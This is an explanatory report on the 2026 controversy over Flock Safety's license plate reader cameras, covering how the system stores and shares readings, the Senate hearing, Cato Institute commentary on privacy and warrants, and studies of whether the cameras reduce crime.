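# The Cato Institute on Flock cameras: public safety, privacy and the limits it proposed

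## How Flock's cameras work and why they became a national dispute

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells American police departments cameras that read the license plates of passing cars and keep a searchable record of where those cars have been. Businesses and homeowners' associations buy them too. In 2026 the cameras became an issue for city councils and candidates for governor, and the subject of a Senate investigation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, devoted an episode of its weekly podcast to the dispute on September 29, and its writers published other pieces on it between August and November. Their arguments about crime, privacy and the law depend a good deal on what the cameras record and who can search those records.

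Flock's cameras are automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which photograph passing vehicles, convert their plates to text and store the text with the time and place. ALPRs are older than Flock. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Senate testimony for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against Flock, Marlow (2026) said they have been used in the United States since the late 1990s. Marlow attributed their recent spread to venture capital, which pushed vendors to sell as many cameras as they could, and to artificial intelligence, which made it practical to search billions of records, far too many for people to search by hand.

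### From a passing car to a stored record

*How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026) is the company's own account of the process. A camera photographs each vehicle that passes. Software turns the plate into text and notes the make, color, body type and any distinguishing marks, and the system adds the time and location to form one reading. The description can include details such as bike racks and bumper stickers, according to *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026). Witnesses often remember a car better than its plate, and an officer can get useful results by searching for "red pick up truck."

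The system compares each new reading with one or more hot lists, which are lists of plates that police are looking for. The best known comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database to which police agencies across the country add entries. Flock Safety says the FBI updates the database daily. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that the FBI's lists cover topics such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person." EFF also found that one list used across the country targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Police departments can also add their own lists.

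When a plate matches, the system may alert officers. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that before sending an alert, the system checks the issuing state as well as the plate and holds back low-confidence readings. An officer should then look at the actual plate before stopping anyone. Some wrongful stops have happened partly because officers skipped this step.

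Whether or not there is a match, the reading goes into a database that Flock manages, where police can find it later. The reading contains no name or address, but this protects drivers less than it might seem to. De Dora and Villegas Bravo, who work for two privacy organizations, point out that Flock's police customers can connect plate numbers to other information in their own records systems.

A reading's retention period is how long it is stored. Flock's default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when Langley announced a new default of seven. The announcement did not by itself shorten retention for existing customers, who keep the period they had already approved. Langley argued for seven days because over 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week, a figure that leaves out searches by detectives who have the full plate. Police can also export readings, or keep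 particular ones longer as evidence in an active investigation.

### One car, one week

A hypothetical nurse drives a green station wagon with a roof rack in a town that has a dozen Flock cameras and keeps their readings for seven days. From Monday to Thursday, the car passes a camera five times. Each time, the system reads the plate, finds no match and stores the reading without any officer looking at it.

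On Friday night a thief steals the nurse's car. The nurse reports the theft on Saturday morning, and police put the plate on a hot list. At 2:10 that afternoon a camera in the next county reads the plate, and the system matches it to the list and alerts a patrol officer, who checks the plate by eye and pulls the driver over. The alert concerns one plate that police already had a reason to look for, and it gives the car's location at that moment.

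On Sunday a detective takes up a burglary that happened on Clinic Road on Tuesday evening. A neighbor remembers a green wagon with something on the roof. The detective has no plate, so the search is for green wagons near Clinic Road between six and eight o'clock, and the nurse's car comes up. Now the detective does have a plate, enters it, and gets the week:

| Time | Camera | Alert |
|---|---|---|
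| Monday, 7:42 a.m. | Bridge Street, eastbound | No |
| Monday, 6:15 p.m. | Bridge Street, westbound | No |
| Tuesday, 6:38 p.m. | Clinic Road | No |
| Wednesday, 7:44 a.m. | Bridge Street, eastbound | No |
| Thursday, 7:55 p.m. | Church Lane | No |
| Saturday, 2:10 p.m. | State highway, next county | Yes |

This is a historical search, a query of stored readings to learn where a vehicle has been. Unlike an alert, which requires the plate to be on a list before the car passes, it can find any car with a stored reading. Nobody suspected the nurse of anything on Tuesday, and that day's reading became relevant only when someone looked it up five days later.

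From the table, the detective can also see roughly when the nurse leaves for work, that the car was near a clinic, and where it was on Thursday evening. A passer-by could have seen any one of these things, but very few people could have seen them all. Combining separate public sightings into a record of someone's movements is called aggregation. Marlow gave the senators the example of a car that turns up near the same church every Tuesday at eight, when Alcoholics Anonymous meets there. A driver who knows about the cameras might skip the meeting to avoid being recorded.

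The system starts deleting the oldest readings the following Monday. In a town that still keeps readings for 30 days, the detective could have searched the past month.

### How a town's cameras join a national network

The detective could work for a different agency, because network sharing lets one agency search readings from other agencies' cameras. Police in another state may be able to run the same query if the nurse's town has agreed to let them.

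Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, described the system as "a national database that customers can search" in a letter to Langley, which his office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026). Flock denies that a single database exists. It says each customer owns its readings and decides whether to share them and with whom. Since August, a city can also limit sharing by type of offense, so it could let a neighboring department search its cameras for a stolen car but not for immigration enforcement.

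Flock's version seems right about ownership, but Hawley's is closer to describing what a police officer can do from a desk. A sheriff's office in Texas once used a Flock tool named "National Lookup" to look for a woman who had had an abortion. According to the Office of Congressman Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat who opened an inquiry into the case, the search covered more than 6,800 networks and over 83,000 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal. The officer needed only one query to search all of these networks, even though each may have belonged to a different local body.

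Cave Creek, Arizona, dropped Flock in August partly because its officials concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once readings left the town's jurisdiction, Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. De Dora and Villegas Bravo add that a police department can begin sharing readings with another agency, including a federal one, without telling the public.

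### The size of the network

Most figures for Flock's size come from Flock. In August 2026 the company told Axios it had more than 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). A volunteer map provides a rough independent check. *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, reports that the map showed over 137,000 automated license plate readers of all makes at the end of August, more than 80 percent of them Flock's. That implies at least 110,000 Flock cameras, which fits the company's number if the volunteers have missed some.

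Flock told NPR that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, published on August 21. On September 5, the Associated Press, also citing the company, reported that the cameras run in 6,000 communities (Rankin, 2026, *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*). These figures count different things, and one county sheriff may well police several communities. Sources agree that the cameras are in 49 states but disagree on which state is missing. Rankin names Alaska, while Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*, names Hawaii.

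The number of plate readings has grown quickly. In 2022 the ACLU quoted Flock's sales pitch to police, which offered a search network with up to 1 billion plate reads a month. In his letter of August 2026, Hawley put the monthly figure at more than 20 billion. That is about 57 a month for every person in the country, by Marlow's arithmetic, and roughly 5,500 a day for each camera.

Nearly all large police departments use ALPRs, but far fewer small ones do. The Congressional Research Service cites federal statistics showing that every department serving more than a million residents reported using them, compared with about 22 percent of all departments.

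### Warrants and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. To do something that counts as a search, such as going through a house, police usually need a warrant, which is a judge's permission in advance. The judge grants it only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

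Agencies on Flock's network can search it without a warrant, as the detective in the example did. The main check on them is Flock's own rule that officers state a reason. By the end of 2026, that reason must include a case code except in emergencies. No federal law deals specifically with police use of ALPRs, and state laws vary widely.

The underlying legal question is whether such a query is a "search" in the constitutional sense, and courts have begun to rule on it. In mid-September, FBI director Kash Patel told senators that local authorities collect the information in places "where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy", according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026). Critics reply that a driver may expect to be seen on Bridge Street without expecting the government to keep a record of where they drove all week. Clare Garvie of New York University's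 Policing Project told NPR that the practical result is the power to look back at where any of us was at any given time.

### How the dispute grew in 2026

Early in 2026, the dispute was largely about immigration. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), an NPR report from February, linked the first wave of local objections to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Then Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, cut ties with Flock after a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs that did not involve Flock. Gioino's *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (2026) reported that Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara had suspended or ended their contracts by early March.

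Over the summer, reports that officers had used the cameras to stalk former partners drew people with no particular interest in immigration into the dispute, and vandals attacked cameras in at least 36 states. The turning point came in August, when Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, switched its cameras off on the 26th and Cave Creek, which leans Republican, followed three hours later. Tempe's police valued the cameras and its monthly audits had found no misuse, but Mayor Corey Woods judged that "the risk of misuse is too great".

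Counts of such decisions vary widely. DeFlock, an activist group that maps the cameras, counted at least 100 cities on August 21, more than 90 on August 26 and more than 130 by September 23. The count appears to dip because NPR's figure included cities that had dropped Flock or a similar vendor, while Fortune's covered only Flock contracts that cities had moved to cancel or reject. Secure Justice, a California group, counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes sheriffs and other institutions, and it logs suspensions and non-renewals as well as terminations. Even 214 is less than 4 percent of the 6,000 communities Flock claims, so most of the network was still in place at the end of August, despite the fast and conspicuous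 revolt.

On August 28, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, barred state agencies from spending public money on the cameras, The Record reported. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's administration ordered plate readers off state highway land. In November, San Diego's council voted to remove its cameras after several members changed their minds (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*). By early December, Flock was cutting 28 percent of its staff after what it called its "most challenging" year, according to a Washington Post item cited in DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a campaigners' digest.

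The cameras also became an issue in the midterm campaigns, where candidates did not split along party lines. Both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban, and both in Wisconsin wanted limits. An August poll by Data for Progress found that 40 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans viewed the cameras unfavorably. Police organizations mostly continued to support them. Mitchell Davis III, head of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, told the AP that removing the cameras was a "huge mistake" and that towns should instead write proper guidelines and punish misuse.

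### The Senate hearing of September 23

Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. In an August 26 letter to Langley, he opened a formal investigation and demanded documents by September 8. He wrote that Congress had never authorized such a network and that Flock's internal policies were in practice the public's only safeguard. In September he widened the inquiry to Flock's competitors, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*.

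For the hearing on September 23 Hawley invited Langley and the chief executives of Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, three other surveillance and security firms. None of them appeared. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses:

- Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver who spent 13 days in jail over a fatal crash after a Flock camera photographed her car about three miles away
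- Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona
- Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer
- Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm
- Chad Marlow of the ACLU

The only police witness, Sheriff Teeple, had stopped using Flock. County residents worried that the pictures showed people as well as cars. When Teeple raised this with Flock, the company replied that the resolution was too low to recognize anyone, but the sheriff was looking at images in which a person was recognizable. Because Langley was absent, no witness argued for the product, so the hearing is a better guide to the objections than to the balance of evidence.

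The senators' agreement is more telling because they had different reasons for concern. Hawley complained that the network records all citizens without suspicion, as if they were criminals. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the panel, said that the number of cameras and the amount of information set the network apart from older plate readers used to collect tolls, and asked Congress to balance privacy and security. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether police could use the cameras to follow women seeking abortions. Marlow answered that it would be easy, and Hawley raised the same worry about people who attend gun shows. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was more divided because she had seen the cameras both save people in danger and lend themselves to abuse in her state, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

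Jordan told the panel that Flock did not store its data securely enough, though the company had recently begun to take the problem more seriously. Jordan asked for mandatory independent security tests. Whitney presented a model law that would require a warrant for most access to historical location data, separately limit the use of current data, and restrict sharing and retention. Whitney called the warrant requirement "the bare minimum" and said that under the model law the cameras could stay on and police could still find a missing child or a stolen car.

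## What the Cato episode of September 2026 said

The Cato Institute, founded in 1977, argues for limited government, free markets and civil liberties. It publishes studies and commentary and files court briefs. Flock is an awkward subject for libertarians because it is a private company whose best-known customers are police departments.

On September 29, six days after the Senate hearing, Cato released *The Controversy Over Flock Cameras* (Neily, 2026), the fourth episode of its weekly podcast. Host Laura Bondank-Harmon interviewed Clark Neily, Cato's senior vice president for legal studies, whose work includes constitutional law and police accountability. An unnamed narrator, not Neily, gives the figures and examples of abuse in the opening minutes. The transcript is machine-generated, and Cato advises readers to check quotations against the audio.

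### The opening

The narrator begins by presenting the dispute as a trade, asking how much privacy and freedom people will give up in the name of security. The narrator grants that the cameras help police "crack cases" and identify stolen cars and suspects, but gives no figures for how many cases they have helped solve or how much harder those cases would have been to solve without Flock.

It is still a real concession, and other Cato writers make it too. In *The Digital Panopticon*, Fox (2026) is far more hostile to Flock than the podcast's narrator but agrees that people commit fewer crimes when they are likely to get caught. Matthew Cavedon, who directs Cato's Project on Criminal Justice, said on *Terms of Engagement* (2026), a podcast from Harvard's Ash Center, that the cameras can be really helpful in emergencies. So new evidence that the cameras solve crimes would not by itself answer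 these critics, who mostly object to the terms on which police use them.

The narrator then describes the harms. The government can track a person's trip to the grocery store, the doctor's office or the movie theater without a warrant or probable cause. Three former sheriff's deputies in Georgia used the cameras to stalk people. Dozens of drivers say police have pulled them over unfairly, some of them at gunpoint.

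Better discipline might stop much of the stalking, and better software and more careful officers might prevent most of the wrongful stops. But the tracking would continue even if every reading were correct and every officer honest, because police buy the system to record where people drive. Strict audits could therefore satisfy someone who cares mainly about stalking, while someone who cares about tracking would want limits on the record itself.

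Next, a member of the public worries that "a handful of tech companies" will know everything about people and where they go. The narrator's worry was instead about how much the government should be able to watch. The opening includes both worries without ranking them, and ends with the question of whether all this is a problem for liberty.

### Neily's account of a plate reader

Bondank-Harmon first asked Neily what the devices are. Neily described them as cameras in public places, for now mostly aimed at traffic, that record license plates and, increasingly, other identifying features such as a particular bumper sticker. The images go into a searchable database. Neily said that investigators who want to know which vehicles left a crime scene during a certain period can, in theory, use the database to identify them.

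This is a historical search like the one for the green wagon, except that it can start without a description of the car. Suppose someone robs a shop at 9:10 p.m. A detective asks for every car that cameras at the two nearest junctions recorded in the next ten minutes, and gets a list of 40. The search doesn't help if the robber left on foot or took a street without a camera. If the robber drove past one of the cameras, the other 39 drivers on the list had nothing to do with the crime.

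Neily's example is a search that starts from a place and a time, with no suspect, while the narrator's example of a trip to the doctor starts from a person whose movements someone wants to know. Both searches use the same stored readings, so it is hard to keep the useful kind and prevent the worrying kind just by changing what the cameras record. A town that deletes readings after a day protects the patient's privacy, but it also loses the record of the robber's car if the detective takes up the case on the third day.

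Neily simplified two points. He called the technology relatively new, which is true of searching billions of readings but not of plate readers. He also spoke of the government having "this database", which leaves out Flock's role in running it.

Neily gave a milder answer about what the cameras can do than Cavedon had given at Harvard a month earlier. Cavedon said the devices had become "people readers" and that an officer could start with a photograph of a person and search for the vehicles that person had been seen in.

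### How the narrator's claims hold up

The narrator put the number of Flock's plate readers at more than 120,000. This is the company's own figure, as *Dems and Republicans Unite Behind a Common Enemy* (Schlott, 2026) made clear in August. Cavedon told the Ash Center hosts that it came from DeFlock and that the total had since risen to about 135,000. He may have mixed up two counts, since 135,000 is close to the volunteer map's total for plate readers of all makes. The narrator's figure is plausible, though nobody outside the company seems to have an exact count.

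The narrator's figure of "more than 20 cities" moving to cancel their contracts was badly out of date. Laperruque (2026) wrote on August 18, in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More*, that dozens of cities had already cancelled. By the day of the Senate hearing, DeFlock's count had passed 130, spread across 20 states according to De Dora and Villegas Bravo. The narrator may have repeated an old news report or confused cities with states. The mistake makes the revolt against Flock look much smaller than it was, which doesn't help Cato's case.

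The narrator also said that Flock is making changes to its cameras. According to *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (Stoddard, 2026), the changes Flock announced in August were to its platform and were meant to calm privacy concerns and address documented abuses by police. They include a shorter default retention period and a compulsory case code, neither of which stops a camera from photographing every car that passes.

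The Georgia claim is the hardest to check, because the narrator did not name the deputies or their county, or say when the stalking happened. Schlott mentions a former deputy accused of using plate readers to stalk a woman, but places the case in Richmond County, Virginia. Georgia also has a Richmond County, so Schlott may have named the wrong state and this may be one of the three deputies, but this is a guess. Other evidence supports the broader point about stalking. Schlott cites the Institute for Justice, which counted 39 cases of police using the cameras for romantic stalking in five years. Cavedon cited a New York Times report that prosecutors had charged 41 officers with misusing such systems.

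There is good evidence for the stops at gunpoint that the narrator blamed on "alleged misuse" of the plate readers. Schlott reports that officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, detained a couple at gunpoint, with a one-month-old child in the back seat, after a Flock camera wrongly flagged their vehicle as stolen. "Misuse" is not quite the right word for the Sherwood stop, because the officers were using the system for its normal purpose and it gave them a false alert.

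The narrator accurately described the common police practice of tracking without a warrant, whatever courts eventually decide about its legality. The picture of the government following someone to the doctor's office needs qualifying, because plate readers record a car at separate points and the trip appears only if there is a camera along the way. Even then, the reading shows only that the car was near the office, and someone has to infer who was driving and why.

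### Cato's other writings on Flock

People at Cato addressed the subject at least six more times between August and November 2026, mostly in outside publications:

- August 12, New York Post: Schlott, a Cato media fellow, reported that left and right had united against the cameras, and that no uniform national rules control who can use the data.
- August 13, Cato's website: Fox, replying to Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, argued that automated surveillance threatens a free society even if it reduces crime.
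- August 25, Harvard: Cavedon's Ash Center interview made the case for requiring a warrant to search past readings, while accepting that the cameras will probably stay.
- October 6, Lawfare, a site about law and national security: Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argued that Flock had promised to read plates and built something that can track dissenters.
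- October 21, Chicago Sun-Times: Fox (2026), in *Restrict Surveillance Systems before America Falls down an Orwellian Abyss*, argued that abuse inevitably follows wherever dragnet databases exist.
- November 13, Free Society, a Cato periodical: Best (2026), in *Surveillance Creep, from Nogales to Pawtucket*, linked the backlash against Flock to surveillance that border communities have long lived with, and found some of the dissent inside law enforcement.

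Schlott's article is a newspaper report that includes comments from a Flock spokesperson and two police officials who praise the cameras. Its Cato source is Patrick Eddington, a senior fellow in homeland security and civil liberties. Eddington told Schlott that collecting data on people going about their daily lives, without any sign of a crime, is "absolutely constitutionally problematic". He also warned people who think they have nothing to hide that it is police and prosecutors who decide whether they have done something wrong.

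Bondank-Harmon, the podcast's host, was not a neutral moderator, and published an article with Cavedon a week after the episode. Cavedon's background is also on one side of these questions. He is a former public defender and a former fellow at the Institute for Justice, which is suing over Flock systems in Virginia and Florida. But he told the Harvard hosts that he comes from a law enforcement family and shares the concern for public safety.

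### Whether Cato has a position

These are the views of named authors and speakers. None of the pieces is a formal statement of the institute's policy, and their authors disagree about how far to go.

Fox wrote that companies which thrive on infringing constitutional rights "should not be economically viable", and urged cities to follow Chandler, Arizona, which stopped using Flock's readers. When asked whether Flock was a net benefit to the country, Cavedon answered that "Flock is a fact". He did not expect a serious national debate about abolishing the cameras. He thought communities should weigh the pros and cons for themselves, since rural Kentucky might reasonably choose differently from Manhattan. Fox and Cavedon want several of the same legal protections, but they would give different advice to a city council deciding whether to renew its Flock contract.

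Stephen Richer, who co-hosts the Harvard program and is a legal fellow at Cato, offered a third Cato view. He said he was probably the most favorable toward law enforcement of the three people in the conversation. He suggested that a defender of the cameras would call the abuses exceptions and say that for each officer who stalks a former partner, police lawfully use the system to solve more than one crime. He also wondered whether the backlash showed democracy working, since reporters had informed the public and some towns had then taken their cameras down.

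Cavedon was less sure. He agreed that reform could deal with many of the abuses but felt it was urgent, and he pointed to reports that police agencies had begun monitoring the social media accounts of Flock's opponents. If those reports are right, it is harder to rely on public pressure to fix the problem, because some agencies are watching their own critics.

Cavedon said in the interview that "we've identified" three points where reform can work: what the cameras record, how long agencies keep the data and who can look at it. He often said "we", presumably meaning his colleagues at Cato, or at least those in his own project. His proposals therefore carry somewhat more institutional weight than one person's opinion column, but his wording does not commit Fox, Neily or Eddington to them.

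Cato takes sides in its own name when it files a court brief. Fox's August article links to its brief in Williamson v. United States, a case about a police camera mounted on a pole. Cavedon mentioned another brief, about the New York police secretly collecting DNA from people in interview rooms. Both briefs concern privacy from the police, but neither case is about license plate readers.

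## Whether the crime-fighting benefit justifies the cameras

Fox wrote his August article in response to Charles Fain Lehman's *In Defense of Flock*, an essay in The Atlantic. Lehman is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They agree about deterrence, but Lehman thinks the cameras are probably worth having and that cities should keep and regulate them, while Fox thinks a free country should refuse them even if they work. Lehman's conclusion depends on how much crime the cameras solve or prevent, and researchers know less about that than Flock's marketing suggests.

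### The case for the cameras

Lehman begins with Jarico Anderson, a rapper and convicted felon who said on a podcast that crime in San Francisco "is over with". Anderson explained that the police find out whenever a car with stolen plates passes one of the city's cameras.

Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. A thief who expects to get away with it has little reason to care whether the sentence is two years or five. In a passage that Saul (2026) reprints in *The Flock surveillance cameras debate*, Lehman gives two ways cameras could reduce crime. Offenders can't commit more crimes on the street while they are in prison, and other people may decide the risk has become too high. Lehman says this "probably" happens in practice.

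Lehman also thinks cameras could make criminal justice less punitive and, by Fox's account, expects them to reduce the number of people who enter the system. Readers who dislike long prison sentences may find this the most attractive part of the essay, because a city that reliably catches car thieves has less reason to punish them harshly as a warning to others.

Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a libertarian think tank's reply to Lehman's essay, lists the safeguards he would accept, including a 30-day limit on storage, a supervisor's approval, logged searches and penalties for misuse. He objects to giving up the cameras altogether for the sake of privacy, which he calls "absolutism".

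City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, has published another defense of plate readers, by Rafael Mangual. He compares them to AMBER Alerts, which ask the public to look out for a particular car after a child's abduction. He adds that nobody has a right not to be photographed in public, and that New York's police have used plate readers since 2006 without any visible loss of freedom.

The comparison to AMBER Alerts works well for hot lists but less well for historical searches, because an AMBER Alert creates no record of the other cars on the road. The New York example fairly challenges predictions of disaster, but drivers rarely learn that police have looked up their plates, so some harm could go unnoticed.

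Defenders of the cameras often fail to distinguish between four benefits: recovering stolen cars, solving crimes already committed, finding missing people and deterring crime. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The largest study so far

Within a week of Lehman's essay, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, released a working paper on what happened after police departments installed Flock cameras. They describe their results in City Journal. Flock gave them the dates on which 216 agencies switched on their first cameras, between 2017 and 2023, and they combined those dates with the agencies' monthly crime reports to the FBI. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company did not pay for the research or influence the findings.

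The researchers could not assign cameras to towns at random, so they compared agencies that installed them with agencies that did not. Suppose car theft falls by 15 percent in towns with new cameras and by 5 percent in similar towns without them. The cameras may have caused the difference, but only if theft in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, West (2026) reports 3,108 comparison agencies. Mourtgos and Adams mention 1,800, apparently counting only agencies of similar population.

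These are their estimates for the year after the cameras arrived:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Car thefts | Down 11% |
| Car thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% |
| Share of car thefts leading to an arrest | Up 15.9% |
| Time to recovery, for cars that police recovered | 0.28 days sooner |
| Recovery across all stolen cars | No detectable improvement |

West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing over Flock systems, and wrote a critique of the paper. His main objections draw on figures that Mourtgos and Adams published themselves.

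### Recovering stolen cars

The last two rows of the table show that the cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that were recovered, though recovered cars came back a little under seven hours sooner. This is surprising. A stolen car should be the easiest case for the system, since police know the plate and want to know where the car is now.

Mourtgos and Adams suggest one reason is that a camera can help only if the stolen car passes it with a readable plate, police have already put that plate on a hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up because the owner finds them or the thief has abandoned or crashed them.

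Flock's own survey of nearly 700 police agencies seems to show something very different. More than 40 percent of its customers reported that its technology helped recover at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Both results could be true. If a camera leads police to a car that a thief left three streets from the owner's home, the department can truthfully report that Flock helped, even if a neighbor would have spotted the car the next morning.

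*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) describes an older randomized experiment with better results for recoveries. Plate readers on patrol cars led to more recoveries and arrests, but theft did not fall. An officer with a reader on the car is already there when a plate matches, whereas officers have to travel to the location when a camera on a pole finds a match. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* also reports that plate readers increase arrests and recoveries, but says their wider effect on crime is unclear.

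### Solving crimes already committed

Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) made a much larger claim, that police solve more than 700,000 crimes a year using the company's technology. Flock Safety surveyed its police customers between April and June 2023 and combined their answers with FBI data. It then used regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other factors steady, and applied the results to all its customers.

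Flock's researchers studied 123 agencies, according to Security Informed, a trade publication. They estimated that one additional camera per sworn officer would raise an agency's clearance rate by 9.1 percent. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by making an arrest. A department with 100 officers would need 100 more cameras for that increase, while the typical agency in the Mourtgos and Adams study had 23 after a year.

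The 10 percent figure is best treated as advertising. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, reports that both of the study's listed authors were Flock employees. They consulted two outside academics, and one of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later criticized the work in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Some crimes solved "using" Flock might also have been solved without it.

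Clearance rates in Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, help test such claims. In February 2026, Langley wrote that a detective there had solved 35 homicides in a year with Flock. But FBI data in Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) show that the city's police cleared 53.4 percent of homicides in 2021 and 48 percent in 2025. The clearance rate for robbery stayed at about 25 percent, and the rate for car theft rose from 9.9 to 10.2 percent. Over roughly the same period, the number of cameras that police could view through the city's surveillance program rose about eightfold.

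These numbers don't prove that plate readers are useless. The camera program also includes ordinary security cameras, and nobody knows how many cases would have gone unsolved without the program. The police chief also gave a much higher homicide clearance rate for 2025, 77.55 percent, and the department did not explain the gap. Still, if cameras had transformed detective work, the city's overall figures should have shown some sign of it.

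Two academic studies each examined fixed plate readers in one city. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) followed car theft and robbery cases in Charlotte, North Carolina, after police installed nearly 100 readers. Police did better with these cases in the areas with the most cameras, but according to Reason Foundation, chance could explain the improvement once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. In *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*, Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) found that police in Atlantic City, New Jersey, solved a larger share of shootings after the network grew, though chance could also explain that difference.

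Mourtgos and Adams had the most encouraging result, the 15.9 percent rise in arrests for car theft. But arrests began to rise three months before the cameras went live. Departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, as Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge, so some of the additional arrests probably came from that push. The rise is also small in absolute terms. Police nationally made an arrest in 8.2 percent of car thefts in 2023, and a 15.9 percent increase would bring that to about 9.5 percent.

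### Finding missing people

Nobody has measured this benefit well. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Flock, cites company data on more than 1,000 missing-person cases that the cameras helped resolve. As with stolen cars, the count doesn't show how many of these people would have come home without the cameras.

A rough count may be good enough, though, because finding even one abducted child in time matters a great deal. Hardly anyone objects to police looking for the car carrying that child. Saul, who finds the cameras dystopian, admits that if his wife were kidnapped, he would fight to use every one of them to find her.

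But police looking for a missing person usually need to know only where one car is now or where it was in the past few hours. The urgency of such a case supports giving them fast access in an emergency, but it is a weak reason to keep records of everyone's journeys for a month to help with ordinary investigations.

### Deterring crime

Deterrence matters most to Lehman's case, and it is hard to measure because deterred crimes never happen. Researchers have run randomized trials, but on an older technology, plate readers used by police patrols. For *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrol cars with readers to some of 30 hot spots in two neighboring jurisdictions and detected no effect on car theft. In an Arizona trial published two years later, some patrols used readers while others checked plates by hand. Reason Foundation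 points out that car thefts fell in the following weeks only where officers had checked by hand. Neither trial is strong evidence about the effect of a fixed camera that monitors a road day and night.

Lehman knew the American evidence was thin and turned to studies of ordinary surveillance cameras abroad. Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* quotes him as saying that cameras reduced crime by about 19 percent in Medellín, 25 percent in Stockholm's subway stations and 20 percent in parts of Montevideo. In China, nearly tripling the number of cameras per person reduced crime by about 10 percent.

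These results suggest that visible cameras can deter crime. They give less support to Flock in particular, because an ordinary camera may deter a thief without keeping a searchable record of where cars have been. Reason Foundation argues that defenders of plate readers should have to show a benefit beyond that of ordinary cameras, which seems fair given how much more these devices record.

Shootings, car theft and property crime fell in Atlantic City after its plate reader network expanded. But the city started a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, and the researchers had no comparison city, so it is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed.

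Mourtgos and Adams found an 11 percent fall in car theft by comparing agencies with and without Flock. Laperruque argues in Tech Policy Press that plate readers are getting credit for a drop in crime that followed the pandemic everywhere, including in places without them. His argument is a good reason to distrust before-and-after figures from a single city, but the comparison Mourtgos and Adams made avoids that problem.

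West's objection is more serious. Thefts in the agencies that bought cameras were already falling, relative to the others, in the four months before the cameras went live. The 11 percent fall also depends on giving more weight to agencies with more car theft. It is no longer statistically significant if each agency counts equally or in proportion to its population, according to Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026). The cameras may help most where theft is worst, as Flock argues, but police are also more likely to buy cameras when theft is unusually high, and unusually high theft tends to fall on its own.

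The comparison with other property crime is more reliable, because on that measure the two groups had moved roughly together beforehand. West accepts that the resulting 5.2 percent figure could be credible evidence of an effect. In a town with 200 car thefts a year and no change in other property crime, it would mean about 10 fewer thefts, compared with 22 if the 11 percent figure is right. Mourtgos and Adams take the smaller fall in other property crime as a sign that the cameras reduced car theft. But a campaign against car theft that began at the same time could have had the same result, since it too would reduce car theft more than burglary.

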